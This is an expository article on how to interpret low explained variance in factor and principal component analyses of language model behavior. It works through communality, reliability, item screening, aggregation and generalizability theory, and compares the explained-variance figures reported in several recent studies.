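# Interpreting Low Explained Variance in Factor Models of Language Model Behavior

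## How a factor model summarizes the behavior of many language models

Factor analysis is a statistical method for describing many correlated measurements with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it to study ability and personality in people, and researchers now also apply it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They score a set of models on many items, each of which is a measured behavior or a questionnaire statement, and look for a few dimensions along which the models differ, such as verbosity or caution. The analysis also gives the percentage of the variance in all the items that the factors account for.

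That percentage can be low even when the dimensions appear reliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models to describe their own typical behavior and found five factors in the answers. The factors were nearly the same in two separate halves of the data, yet together they explained 31.2% of the variance. This percentage combines several quantities that the factor model separates, so it doesn't by itself show that the factors miss more than two thirds of what distinguishes these language models, nor does the replication justify ignoring it.

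The method goes back to Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). According to Shalizi's *Factor Models* (2016), Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were all correlated, and he attributed the pattern to one common factor, general intelligence. Larger batteries of tests turned out to need more than one factor, and Thurstone's *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) set out a version of the method that allows any number. Researchers still use essentially that version.

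### The data table and the common factor model

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each language model and one column for each item. A typical item in Contreras reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for," and the language model rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Since a language model may answer differently each time, every item went to every language model 30 times, and each repetition counts as one run. Averaging over runs gives a table of 25 rows and 240 columns. (The main analysis kept the runs as separate rows, which affects what the 31.2% is a percentage of.)

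Researchers usually standardize each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of items. Variance here means how much the rows differ. If every language model displayed a behavior to the same degree, that behavior would have no variance, and researchers would have to leave it out of the analysis, however important it was.

The common factor model treats each standardized score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus a remainder:

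x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's scores on the items, f is its unobserved position on each factor, and e holds the remainders, one per item. The matrix Λ (capital lambda) holds the loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. A loading is the strength of an item's relation to a factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor.

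Some of the assumptions behind this equation are only a choice of units, such as giving every factor a variance of 1. Shalizi locates the real content in what the factor model rules out. The remainder of an item may not correlate with the factors, and it may not correlate with the remainder of any other item. It follows that two items can correlate only through factors they share. With a single factor, the correlation between items i and j is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. With several uncorrelated factors, one computes this product for each factor and adds the results. For all items at once, the rule is

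R = ΛΛ′ + Ψ

where R is the table of correlations among the items, Λ′ is Λ with rows and columns interchanged, and Ψ (capital psi) has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The correlations between different items lie off the diagonal of R. Ψ contributes nothing there, so the loadings alone have to produce them. On the diagonal every entry of R is 1, the variance of a standardized item, and Ψ makes up whatever the loadings leave short.

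### What the remainder contains

Each diagonal entry is therefore an item's variance, written as the sum of its communality and its uniqueness. The communality is the part that the factors account for, and the uniqueness is the rest. When the factors are uncorrelated, the communality equals the sum of the item's squared loadings.

Thurstone further divided uniqueness into specific variance and error variance. Specific variance is stable but belongs to only one item. For example, some language models might consistently apologize at length for small errors, without this habit correlating with any other item on the list. Error variance is the part that would not recur if the researcher repeated the measurement. Reliability is the proportion of variance that does recur. It equals communality plus specific variance, so an item's communality can never exceed its reliability.

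The factor model combines specific variance and error variance because, as Thurstone noted, both are unique to each test. Suppose that two items each have a communality of .30, and therefore a uniqueness of .70. The first has a reliability of .95, so 65% of its variance is stable behavior that no factor captures. The second has a reliability of .35, so only 5% of its variance is. The correlation matrix can't distinguish the two items; that takes repeated measurement or other outside evidence. The 68.8% of variance that Contreras's factors leave unexplained could in principle be nearly all noise or nearly all stable, idiosyncratic behavior.

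Shalizi calls the whole diagonal entry of Ψ, including error, "specific variance", and Revelle (2012) calls it "uniqueness" in *Constructs, Components, and Factor Models*.

### A worked example

The share of variance explained is the average communality over all items. With uncorrelated factors, it equals the sum of all the squared loadings divided by the number of items. For example, if six items load on a single factor at .8, .7, .6, .5, .4 and .3, the squared loadings sum to 1.99, so the factor explains about 33% of the variance.

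| Item | Loading | Communality | Uniqueness | r with item 1 | r with item 2 | r with item 3 | r with item 4 | r with item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | .64 | .36 | | | | | |
| 2 | .7 | .49 | .51 | .56 | | | | |
| 3 | .6 | .36 | .64 | .48 | .42 | | | |
| 4 | .5 | .25 | .75 | .40 | .35 | .30 | | |
| 5 | .4 | .16 | .84 | .32 | .28 | .24 | .20 | |
| 6 | .3 | .09 | .91 | .24 | .21 | .18 | .15 | .12 |

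The communalities sum to 1.99. Dividing by six gives .33, so the factor explains 33% of the variance, about the same as Contreras's five factors do. But the first two items correlate at .8 × .7 = .56, and a researcher who saw that correlation would have little doubt that the items had something in common. The percentage is low because the loadings are squared, so a loading of .5 adds .25 to the sum and a loading of .3 adds only .09. A loading has to exceed .7 for the factor to explain even half of an item's variance.

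The single factor in this example reproduces all 15 correlations exactly because I constructed them that way. Exact reproduction is still a demanding condition, since six loadings have to generate 15 numbers. With one factor, certain products of correlations must be equal. For items 1 to 4, the correlation of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 (.56 × .30) must equal the correlation of items 1 and 4 times that of items 2 and 3 (.40 × .42), and both come to .168. If the first two items correlated at .30 instead of .56, with everything else unchanged, no set of six loadings could reproduce all the correlations exactly. Spearman checked equalities of this kind in his data on school grades. The compression is far greater in a large study. With 240 items and five factors, 1,200 loadings have to reproduce 28,680 correlations.

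### Fitting correlations and explaining variance

A factor model's fit depends on how well its loadings reproduce the observed correlations, which are the off-diagonal cells of the correlation matrix. The share of variance it explains depends on the communalities, which belong to the diagonal. Ψ can make up any difference between the communalities and the observed variances, and thus a factor model can reproduce every correlation perfectly while leaving most of the variance unexplained.

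Contreras used minimum residual extraction, or minres. Revelle describes it as a method that leaves out the diagonal of the correlation matrix and finds the loadings that minimize the squared errors in the remaining cells. Minres does not maximize explained variance, so the 31.2% is a by-product of the fitting.

An example from Revelle shows how far the share of explained variance can fall while the structure stays the same. Six items load on one factor at .9, .8, .7, .6, .5 and .4. The factor reproduces every correlation and explains 45% of the variance. If all the correlations are halved, one factor still reproduces every one of them, and the items' loadings stay in the same proportions, but the explained share drops to 23%. Random error alone could halve the correlations if it added noise to each item equal to the item's original variance. The items would then be much worse measures of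 the underlying dimension, but the dimension would be just as real.

The choice of items has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher adds six items to the six in the table above, and the new items correlate with nothing. The original loadings and correlations stay the same, but the explained share falls from 33% to 17% because the same 1.99 is divided by twelve instead of six.

A factor model can also explain more of the variance yet fit worse. Shalizi fits one factor to eight measurements of the US states in the 1970s, including income, illiteracy, life expectancy and the murder rate. The factor explains 40% of the variance, more than in the six-item example, but a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that one factor is enough (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹). Shalizi also cites simulations by Peterson in which factors easily explained 40% or 50% of the variance in data that no factor model had generated.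 Researchers should therefore judge fit with tests of fit, not by the share of variance explained.

A low share of explained variance can still be a problem. Shalizi grants that a factor model can be correct while the unique part of the data is as large as the common part, but adds that it is then "perhaps not so useful." A language model's position on the factors predicts its score on an item poorly when that item's communality is low, even if the factors reproduce the correlations well. A factor model with a low share may also fit poorly. Contreras reports that the five factors fall short of the conventional thresholds for fit, which is a separate weakness from the 31.2% and needs its own explanation.

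### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Many studies use the word "factors" loosely for the results of principal component analysis, which is a different technique. A principal component is a weighted sum of the items, with weights that capture as much of the total variance as possible, whereas the factor model treats each item as a weighted sum of unobserved factors plus a remainder. In Revelle's notation, components represent the correlation matrix as R = CC′, with no counterpart to Ψ. Principal component analysis starts from the full correlation matrix, with ones on the diagonal, so it tries to capture all of an item's variance, including its specific variance and error. Factor analysis replaces the ones with estimated communalities. Revelle reports that the psychologist Raymond Cattell called component analysis a closed model and factor analysis an open one, because factor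 analysis leaves some variance to be explained even after it has accounted for the common variance.

For the six items in the table, the first principal component explains 43% of the variance, compared with 33% for the factor, but it reproduces the correlations between items less accurately. Multiplying two items' component loadings to estimate their correlation, as one would with a factor, overstates all 15 correlations by .07 to .13. The component's loadings are larger because the component includes some of each item's unique variance.

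Extracting more components explains more variance but does not necessarily reproduce the correlations better. In Revelle's six-item example, one factor explains 45% of the variance and reproduces every correlation. One component explains 53%, two explain 66% and three explain 78%, but the largest error in any correlation grows from .11 to .15 to .18. Someone choosing by explained variance would pick three components, even though a single factor generated the data.

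Component analysis and factor analysis often group items similarly. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) cites a rule from Rietveld and Van Hout that the two methods produce similar patterns of loadings but different amounts of explained variance. The difference is largest when communalities are low, the case of most interest here, so percentages of explained variance from the two methods should not be presented side by side without a warning.

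### Eigenvalues, rotation and factor scores

An eigenvalue is the variance that one component captures, in units of one standardized item. The eigenvalues of all the components add up to the number of items, so the first component in the six-item example, with an eigenvalue of 2.57, captures 2.57 divided by 6, or 43%, of the variance. If communalities replace the ones on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, the first eigenvalue becomes 1.99 and the other five are zero. Researchers often use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep, for instance through parallel analysis, which compares them with the eigenvalues of random data.

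Rotation expresses the same factors along different axes, usually so that each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. It changes the loadings but leaves the communalities, the reproduced correlations and the total explained share unchanged. In Revelle's analysis of eight body measurements, two factors explain 55% and 19% of the variance before rotation and 41% and 33% after it, for a total of 74% both times. An individual factor's share depends partly on the analyst's choice of axes, and every choice fits the data equally well. Some rotations, including the one Contreras used, let the factors correlate. A loading is then a regression weight instead of a correlation, and the squared loadings no longer add up exactly to the communality.

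A factor score is an estimate of a language model's position on a factor, which can't be observed directly. One common method weights the items to minimize the expected squared error. Contreras used a simpler method, averaging the items that belong to a factor after reversing those that point the other way. Either method can work well even when the explained share is low, because the unique parts of different items are uncorrelated and partly cancel in the sum. In the six-item example, the factor explains only a third of the variance in the items, but a plain average of them would correlate with the factor at .85 and the best-weighted sum at .89.

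## What published studies report, and what their percentages are percentages of

Studies that look for dimensions in language model behavior report explained variance ranging from 12% to 78%. The 31.2% in Contreras is well below the highest of these figures, but ranking them would mean very little because the studies differ in what they put in the rows and columns of the data table, which items they removed beforehand, and whether they extracted factors or components. Each of these choices can change the percentage even if the language models behave in exactly the same way.

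### Four studies and their figures

The 240 items in Contreras cover 12 candidate behaviors, such as hedging and refusing requests, with 20 items each, and the 25 language models come from 17 developers. The factor analysis used only the first 15 of each model's 30 runs. This gives 375 rows, one per run, each weighted 1/15 so that every model counts once. The five factors are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), which explains 8.0% of the variance, deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment), with 7.8%, guardedness, with 5.5%, boldness, with 5.0%, and verbosity, with 4.9%. Contreras attributes the remaining 68.8% to item-specific and error variance, and expects these to dominate when 240 heterogeneous items enter the analysis and only 100 are retained.

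These percentages are shares of the total variance of all 240 items across the 375 rows, which includes any variation between runs of the same language model. A second analysis, on answers averaged over runs, recovered nearly the same factors, but Contreras does not report how much variance they explained.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied behavior instead of self-descriptions. They used trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a language model working as an agent, for example fixing a bug or searching the web with software tools. They sampled 27,803 of 345,667 public trajectories, and the sample covers 80 language models and 12 kinds of task. From it they computed two sets of items, which they call features. For the functional features, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned passages in each step to ten groups of actions,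 such as planning, reasoning and executing. The researchers then calculated how often each group occurs, when in the trajectory it occurs, and what follows it. The linguistic features come from LIWC-22, a program that counts the words in a text that belong to categories such as pronouns or politeness.

The researchers subtracted the average effect of each task and of each harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, and then screened out most of the features. They averaged each remaining feature over each language model's trajectories, standardized the averages, and factor-analyzed the functional and linguistic features separately. Two factors, called planful and deliberate, explain 43% and 35% of the variance in the standardized averages of the 31 remaining functional features, or 78% together. Four factors, called talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist, explain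 28%, 19%, 17% and 7% of the variance for the 48 remaining linguistic features, or 71% together.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires written for people, one item per request. The questionnaires cover personality, emotion, values and well-being, and contain 1,354 usable items in total. The researchers condensed each questionnaire into one score per language model, a weighted sum of the model's answers, and then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 rows and 45 columns. The first component explains 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, the second 12.0%, and the first five together 74.0%. Plisiecki and colleagues state that the 47.1% refers to these scores, not to the item responses.

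The last of the four figures concerns ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what language models can do. The analysis covers benchmarks created in 2023 or later and language models with at least eight scores. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest. It estimated missing scores from the five most similar cases. The first component captures about half of the variance in the scores, and its weights on the benchmarks are all positive. Factor analysis of such scores goes back at least to Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors among 29 language models.

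### Unrelated items

Adding six unrelated items to the six-item example halved the explained share, and the effect can be much greater in a large item pool. Suppose 20 items load on one factor at .7, so the factor explains 49% of their variance. If the table also contains 220 items unrelated to the factor, the squared loadings still sum to 20 × .49 = 9.8, but dividing by 240 instead of 20 gives an explained share of 4.1%.

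The verbosity factor in Contreras seems to fit this description, with 19 defining items and 4.9% of the variance among all 240 items. However, the published loadings suggest that dilution isn't the main reason for the low total. Contreras kept an item if its main loading was at least .40 and its loadings on all other factors were below .30. The squared main loadings of the 100 kept items average only .29, and the averages for the five factors range from .28 to .32. A factor therefore typically explains less than a third of the variance even among the items that define it.

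Also, at least some of the 140 dropped items are related to the factors. Because the factors explain 31.2% of the variance across 240 items, the squared loadings sum to about 75. The main loadings of the 100 kept items contribute 29 of this, and their weaker loadings can contribute at most 36, because each item has four of them, all below .30. The items that Contreras dropped must contribute at least 10, and probably a good deal more, since few of the weaker loadings are likely to be close to .30. Removing the dropped items would therefore raise the share far less than removing the 220 unrelated items does in the example above, so the heterogeneity of the item pool explains only part of the 68.8% of variance left unexplained.

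### Single answers, sums and averages

The columns of the table can hold single answers or combinations of many. Combining answers raises the share of variance explained, because their unique parts partly cancel, as they do in factor scores.

Suppose that all items correlate with each other at .25. One factor can account for these correlations if every item loads on it at .5, and it then explains 25% of the variance in single items. If the researcher instead analyzes sums of ten items, each sum has a variance of 32.5, from ten item variances of 1 and 90 covariances of .25. Each sum's unstandardized loading on the factor is 10 × .5 = 5, so the factor explains 5² = 25 of the 32.5, or 77% of the variance in the sums.

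More generally, if the items correlate equally and a factor explains a proportion r of the variance in single items, the proportion it explains in sums of k items is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. For sums of 30 items that correlate at .25, it gives 91%.

The questionnaires in Plisiecki and colleagues contain 30 items on average, so the 47.1% applies to sums of about 30 items. Plisiecki and colleagues also report the share of item variance that the first dimension explains within each questionnaire, and most of these figures are much lower than 47.1%. They are as low as 12.0% for a scale on the Protestant work ethic, 14.8% for one on individualism and collectivism, and 16.2% for one on self-monitoring. The median is 30.4%, close to the total in Contreras. Only four questionnaires exceed 47.1%. One of them, a coping inventory, reaches 100% because only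 two language models answered all of its items, and a single component always accounts for the whole difference between two rows.

A typical questionnaire's first dimension thus explains less of the variance in its own items than the overall component explains in the scores of all 45 questionnaires, even though the 45 together cover a much wider range of content. Part of the reason is that Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each item by its relation to the questionnaire's first dimension among the language models, instead of using the usual scoring keys. Each score therefore emphasizes whatever its items have in common.

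Each benchmark score also combines results from many separate problems. Epoch AI reports that one component explains half of the variance in these scores, but that figure does not measure how well the component would predict success on a single problem.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over trajectories, with almost 350 per language model in their sample. For every feature that passed the screening, they report the share of variance among single trajectories that lies between language models. For the 31 functional features, this share averages 17% and never exceeds 36%. The rest is variation among trajectories of the same language model, and averaging removes most of it before the factor analysis.

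To express the 78% in terms of single trajectories, we can multiply each feature's communality by the proportion of its variance that lies between language models, then average the products. The result, about 14%, is roughly the share of variance among single trajectories that the two factors account for through differences between language models. A factor analysis of the trajectories themselves would give a different figure, because features can also rise and fall together across trajectories from the same language model. But Contreras kept runs as separate rows, so the 31.2% is more comparable to the 14% than to the 78%.

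### Screening items before the analysis

Contreras calculated the share of variance explained for all 240 items and chose the best 100 afterward. The factor analysis even included four items on which the language models' averages spanned less than half a point on the five-point scale.

Zhao and colleagues first selected features using three tests. They split the trajectories for each combination of language model and task into random halves and required a feature's averages in the two halves to agree with a reliability of at least .70. They then required the differences between language models to recur across kinds of task, with an average correlation of at least .30. Finally, at least 10% of a feature's variance had to lie between language models. Of the 318 candidates, 179 passed the first test, 118 of these also passed the second, and 79 passed all three.

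These tests suit the researchers' purpose of finding traits that a language model carries from task to task. None of them requires a feature to correlate with other features, so the screening doesn't directly select for a factor. It still raises the share of variance explained, because the first test removes unreliable features, which necessarily have low communalities.

Discarding features could greatly inflate the published percentages. The 78% excludes 180 of the 211 functional candidates. If the two factors explained none of the variance in those 180, they would explain 11% across the full set. For the linguistic features, the same calculation turns 71% into 32%. Both results are lower limits, because the discarded features probably have some relation to the factors. The true shares lie between these limits and the published figures.

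A study can also both screen items and combine them. Suppose 20 of 240 items correlate with each other at .25 and the rest correlate with nothing. One factor explains 2.1% of the total variance across all 240 items. If a researcher drops the 220 unrelated items, the factor explains 25% of the variance in the remaining 20. If the researcher then adds those 20 up into two sums of ten, it explains 77% of the variance in the sums. All three percentages are correct and describe the same factor in the same answers.

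### Items that overlap by construction

Two items can correlate simply because a researcher computed them from the same observations. Suppose that ten behaviors are unrelated. If the researcher adds nine slightly different measures of the first behavior, 10 of the 19 items will correlate almost perfectly. One factor will then explain about 53% of the variance, although the language models differ in the same ways as before.

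Many of the functional features in Zhao and colleagues overlap like this. All 211 candidates derive from the same labels for ten groups of actions, and 20 of the 31 that passed the screening refer to planning or reasoning by name. One is the proportion of all labels that are planning. Six others are the probabilities that a step with planning follows a step with reasoning, executing, evaluation, reflection, deciding or earlier planning. If an agent planned in 90% of its steps, at random, all six probabilities would be 90%. If it planned in 20%, they would all be 20%, so the six features would measure the same quantity. Real agents don't plan at random, so the features carry some separate information, but all six load on the planful factor, at .66 to .90.

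Labeling errors can also affect several features at once, because anything that GPT-OSS-120B mistakes for planning affects the proportion and all six probabilities. If such mistakes are more common with some language models' writing than with others', they add to the correlations among the features. In a check on 56 steps, a person found planning in 11 and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22. Their agreement on planning was low, with a Cohen's kappa of .22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

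The linguistic features also overlap. The count of all pronouns includes personal pronouns such as "I", "we" and "you", each of which is a separate feature.

The planful factor may still be real, since language models could easily differ in how often they state a plan. But the two factors explain 78% of the variance in the listed features, not 78% of all the ways in which agents differ. A different list, with one measure per action, might give a much lower figure for the same agents. By contrast, Contreras cut redundant items before giving the questionnaire to the language models, which tends to lower the explained share.

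### The language models in the table

A factor can only explain differences among the language models that the researcher included. Suppose an item loads on a factor at .7, so the factor accounts for .49 of its variance and the remaining .51 is unique. Now the researcher replaces the language models with a more uniform group that has half the standard deviation on the factor. The factor's contribution falls to a quarter of .49, or about .12. If the unique part stays at .51, the factor now explains 19% of the variance instead of 49%. In a more diverse group, with twice the original standard deviation, it would explain 79%, even though the item is equally sensitive to the factor in all three groups.

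The groups of language models in these studies vary a great deal. Zhao and colleagues included models from GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version, to GPT-5.6. Scores on the responsible factor correlate with release date at −.68, so release date accounts for 46% of their variance, and the scores would probably vary much less in a table limited to recent models. Two old models, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, score 4.33 and 3.23 standard deviations above the average on this factor. Because variance depends on squared distances from the average, these two account for more than a third of the variance in the scores.

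Uniformity doesn't always lower the explained share of variance. If shared and unique variance shrink by the same proportion, that share stays the same. It depends on the ratio of shared to unique variance, which can differ between groups.

For the same reason, a percentage obtained from people doesn't carry over to language models. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people and 24 language model configurations 42 scenarios in which several parties have a claim to the same object, such as a necklace that one person made from another's gold. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants. The researchers derived principal components from the people's answers alone, then placed the language models on them. The first three components explain 28.9% of the variance in the people's answers. Across the first 18 components, the language models' variance was 32.6% of the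 human variance, and it was smaller on every one. A component analysis of the language models' own answers could give a higher or lower figure than 28.9%.

The prompt changes the variance too. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the same 50 language models to answer as a typical person would, the variance of a typical item fell by about 61%. When they asked the models to answer as themselves, in terms of functional analogs to human experience, it rose by about 20%. With that prompt, the first component explained 41.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores instead of 47.1%.

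### Components, units and missing scores

The figures from Plisiecki and colleagues for all questionnaires and from Epoch AI are for components, while those from Contreras and from Zhao and colleagues are for factors. In the six-item example, the component explained 43% of the variance and the factor 33%, but the difference can be small when there are many columns. If the 45 questionnaire scores all correlated equally, a first component explaining 47.1% would correspond to a single factor explaining 45.9%. In this case, the distinction matters much less than the fact that the columns are sums.

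The units of measurement can matter more. Suppose five items load on a factor at .8 and five others are unrelated to it. If all ten are standardized, the factor explains 5 × .64 / 10 = 32% of the variance. Now suppose the researcher leaves the items in their original units, and the five related items each have a variance of 4 while the others each have a variance of 1. The factor then explains 5 × 4 × .64 = 12.8 of the total variance of 25, or 51%, because items with larger variances count for more.

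Plisiecki and colleagues used both calculations. When the respondents who answered every item outnumbered the items in a questionnaire, they extracted factors from standardized answers. For the other questionnaires, they extracted components from answers in the original units. They warn that the two kinds of percentage aren't directly comparable, so the 12.0% explained by a factor in the work ethic scale shouldn't be compared with the 28.9% explained by a component in the HEXACO personality inventory.

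Standardizing has a drawback too, since it gives small differences between language models as much weight as large ones. On the deference scale in Contreras, every language model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, so all of them rejected a deferential description of themselves and differed only in how firmly. Once standardized, these scores count as much as those on responsiveness, which ran from 1.49 to 3.79. In the original units, deference would account for a smaller share of the total variance. Epoch AI does not mention standardizing its benchmark scores. If it did not, the benchmarks on which language models differ most have the greatest influence on the first component.

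Researchers also fill in missing data in different ways. Epoch AI estimates missing values from similar language models. These estimates mostly reflect a model's general level and have few peculiarities of their own, so they tend to increase the first component's share. Plisiecki and colleagues replaced missing answers with the average, which tends to weaken correlations. They filled in only 3.2% of the answers this way, but this affected 48 of the 50 scores on the coping inventory, which therefore contributes almost nothing but noise to the overall component.

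### The number of dimensions

The share of variance explained also depends on how many dimensions the researcher keeps. Contreras kept five factors although parallel analysis suggested 19. Keeping 19 would have explained more of the variance, but it would have added many small factors that Contreras considered artifacts of the method.

Some researchers decide how many factors to keep by setting a share of variance that the factors must explain. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analyzed the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they interpret as skills such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose eight partly by a threshold of 85% of cumulative variance. A study that follows this rule can't report a low share, because if its tasks had less in common, it would keep more factors to reach the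 threshold. The number of factors needed is therefore the informative figure, and going from 44 tasks to eight factors is a less striking reduction than the 85% might suggest.

The percentages also differ in how many dimensions they cover, so the table below gives that number with each share. The 47.1% in Plisiecki and colleagues and the half in Epoch AI are for the first component, which is always the largest. The largest factor in Contreras explains 8.0%, but that is after rotation, which spreads the variance more evenly across the five factors.

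| Study | Rows | Columns | Preprocessing | Denominator | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 375 runs of 25 language models | 240 self-report items | Weights of 1/15 per run; no screening of items | Variance of single answers, within and between language models | 31.2% (five factors) |
| Zhao and colleagues, functional | 80 language models | 31 of 211 features | Task and harness effects removed; features screened, averaged over trajectories and standardized | Variance of averages between language models | 78% (two factors) |
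| Zhao and colleagues, linguistic | 80 language models | 48 of 107 features | Same as for the functional features | Variance of averages between language models | 71% (four factors) |
| Plisiecki and colleagues, all questionnaires | 50 language models | 45 questionnaire scores | Weighted sums of about 30 items each, standardized | Variance of questionnaire scores | 47.1% (first component) |
| Plisiecki and colleagues, single questionnaires except the coping inventory | 9 to 48 language models with complete answers | 5 to 100 items | Standardized for factors, original units for components | Variance of item responses | 12.0% to 64.0% (first factor or component) |
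| Epoch AI | Language models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created in 2023 or later | Highest score across reasoning settings; missing scores estimated | Variance of benchmark scores | About half (first component) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 language models | 44 tasks | Scores averaged over three prompts and standardized | Variance of task scores | 85% as a threshold (eight factors) |
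| Xiao and colleagues | 108 people | Points given to claimants in 42 scenarios | Components derived from people's answers only | Variance of answers between people | 28.9% (three components) |

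## How much of the unexplained variance is noise

The five factors in Contreras leave 68.8% of the variance unexplained. If most of that is error, the factors already account for most of the stable variance in the answers, and extracting more factors would add little. If most of it is specific variance, the language models differ in many stable ways that the factors don't capture.

### Reliability as a ceiling

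Since an item's communality can't exceed its reliability as long as the errors of different items are uncorrelated, the explained share can't exceed the average reliability of the items. Dividing one by the other gives the explained share of reliable variance:

average communality / average reliability

To estimate an item's reliability, a researcher can give the item to each language model several times, say 15. The variance among one language model's 15 answers, averaged over all the language models, estimates the run variance. The variance among the language models' average answers slightly overestimates the stable variance between them, because it also includes a fifteenth of the run variance. If the run variance is .30 and the averages have a variance of .22, the stable variance is .22 − .30/15 = .20. A single answer then has a reliability of .20/(.20 + .30) = .40, and an average of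 15 answers has a reliability of .20/.22 = .91.

The ceiling therefore depends on whether the table contains single answers or averages. If an item has a between-model variance of .5 and a run variance of .5, the ceiling for single answers is 50%, so factors that explain 31% of the total variance account for 62% of the explainable variance. For averages of 15 runs, the ceiling is .5 / (.5 + .5/15), or 94%, so factors that explain 31% of the total account for only a third of the explainable variance.

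These two results could not come from the same answers. Factors that explain 31% of the variance in single answers would explain about 58% of the variance in the averages, because averaging removes error but not shared variance.

### Which repetitions count

Repeating an item word for word shows how much a language model's answers vary between runs, but not whether the model would respond similarly to a paraphrase. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates a separate variance for each condition that a researcher could have chosen differently. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to scores that language models assign to texts. The same approach works when the language models are themselves being measured.

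For one item in several wordings, each with several runs, the answer of a language model is

x = μ + m + w + mw + e

Here μ is the overall average, m is the language model's stable deviation from it, and w is the effect of a wording on all language models alike. The interaction mw is a particular language model's reaction to a particular wording, and e is the variation between runs. The effect w doesn't change how the language models compare with each other, so it drops out when the researcher studies correlations. With n_w wordings and n_r runs of each, the reliability of the average is

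σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/n_w + σ²(e)/(n_w n_r)]

which generalizability theory calls the generalizability coefficient. Suppose the three variances are .5, .2 and .3. Fifteen runs of one wording give a coefficient of .69, while one run of each of 15 wordings gives .94 for the same number of answers. A researcher who only ever used one wording would count its interaction with the language models as stable variance, and would report a reliability of .97.

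Each further source of variance needs its own kind of repetition.

| Source of variance | Meaning | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Some language models score higher on all items | The same items with several language models |
| Item | All language models score higher on some items | Several items; standardizing the columns removes this part |
| Language model × item | A language model's stable deviation on a particular item | Each item at least twice per language model, to separate this part from run variance |
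| Language model × wording | A language model reacts differently to equivalent wordings of an item | At least two wordings per item, each with several runs |
| Run | Answers differ although the input is identical | The identical input |
| Language model × rater | A rater favors the outputs of some language models | At least two raters for the same outputs |

The last row matters when people or other language models rate the behavior. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses this kind of design for student essays, with separate variances for persons, tasks, raters and their interactions. Rater variance can be large. In Contreras, agreement among people rating the same chatbot responses ranged from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

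Kishore uses simulated data to show that repeating only the runs can be misleading. Three language models rate 120 short texts using four versions of the instructions, with five runs of each combination. When the language model and instructions stay the same, the agreement between runs is .91 to .94. The generalizability coefficient for one rating is only .74, because the language models disagree about which texts are better and the wording of the instructions also matters. Five runs raise the coefficient to .78, but four ratings spread over two language models and two versions of the instructions raise it to .88.

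Whether a source of variance counts as error depends on the claim. Language models' reactions to the wording of the 240 statements are error if the claim is about verbosity in general. A researcher who only wants to describe how models answer these exact statements can treat the wording as fixed and count those reactions as part of what the study measures.

These estimates need enough repetitions to be precise. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in strictness among the three language models is .077, with a 95% confidence interval from .020 to 4.136.

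### Variance in 74.9 million word ratings

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) report the largest published separation of this kind in *Machine individuality*. They asked 10 open-weight language models to rate 107,083 words on 14 properties, such as how concrete a word is, how arousing it is, or how strongly people associate it with men or women. Each model rated every word five times on every property, which gave about 74.9 million usable ratings. Each prompt contained one word and a rating scale adapted from an earlier study with people.

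For each property, they fitted a crossed random-effects model, a statistical method that estimates several overlapping sources of variance at once:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Language model j gives word i the rating y_ijk in repetition k. The term τ_i is the part of the rating that all the language models share, for example that "hammer" is more concrete than "justice". The bias β_j is language model j's tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the word. The idiosyncrasy ι_ij is language model j's stable deviation on word i after the shared part and the bias are removed. The residual ε_ijk varies between repetitions.

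On average over the 14 properties, the shared part accounts for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. That leaves 51.0% for bias and residual together, which Kriegmair and Wulff separate only in a chart. Idiosyncrasy ranges from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for gender association. To check that the method doesn't produce idiosyncrasy by itself, they simulated data without idiosyncrasy 100 times for each property. The method's estimates of idiosyncrasy stayed below 0.033% of the variance.

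These percentages have a different denominator from those in a factor analysis, because the total includes the differences between words. In a table with language models as rows and words as columns, standardizing the columns would remove the 32.1% due to those differences. Idiosyncrasy makes up about a quarter of the remaining 67.9%. If the other 51.0% were all residual, a single rating would have a reliability of about .25, and an average of five ratings about .62. Any bias within that 51.0% would raise both figures, because bias is also stable.

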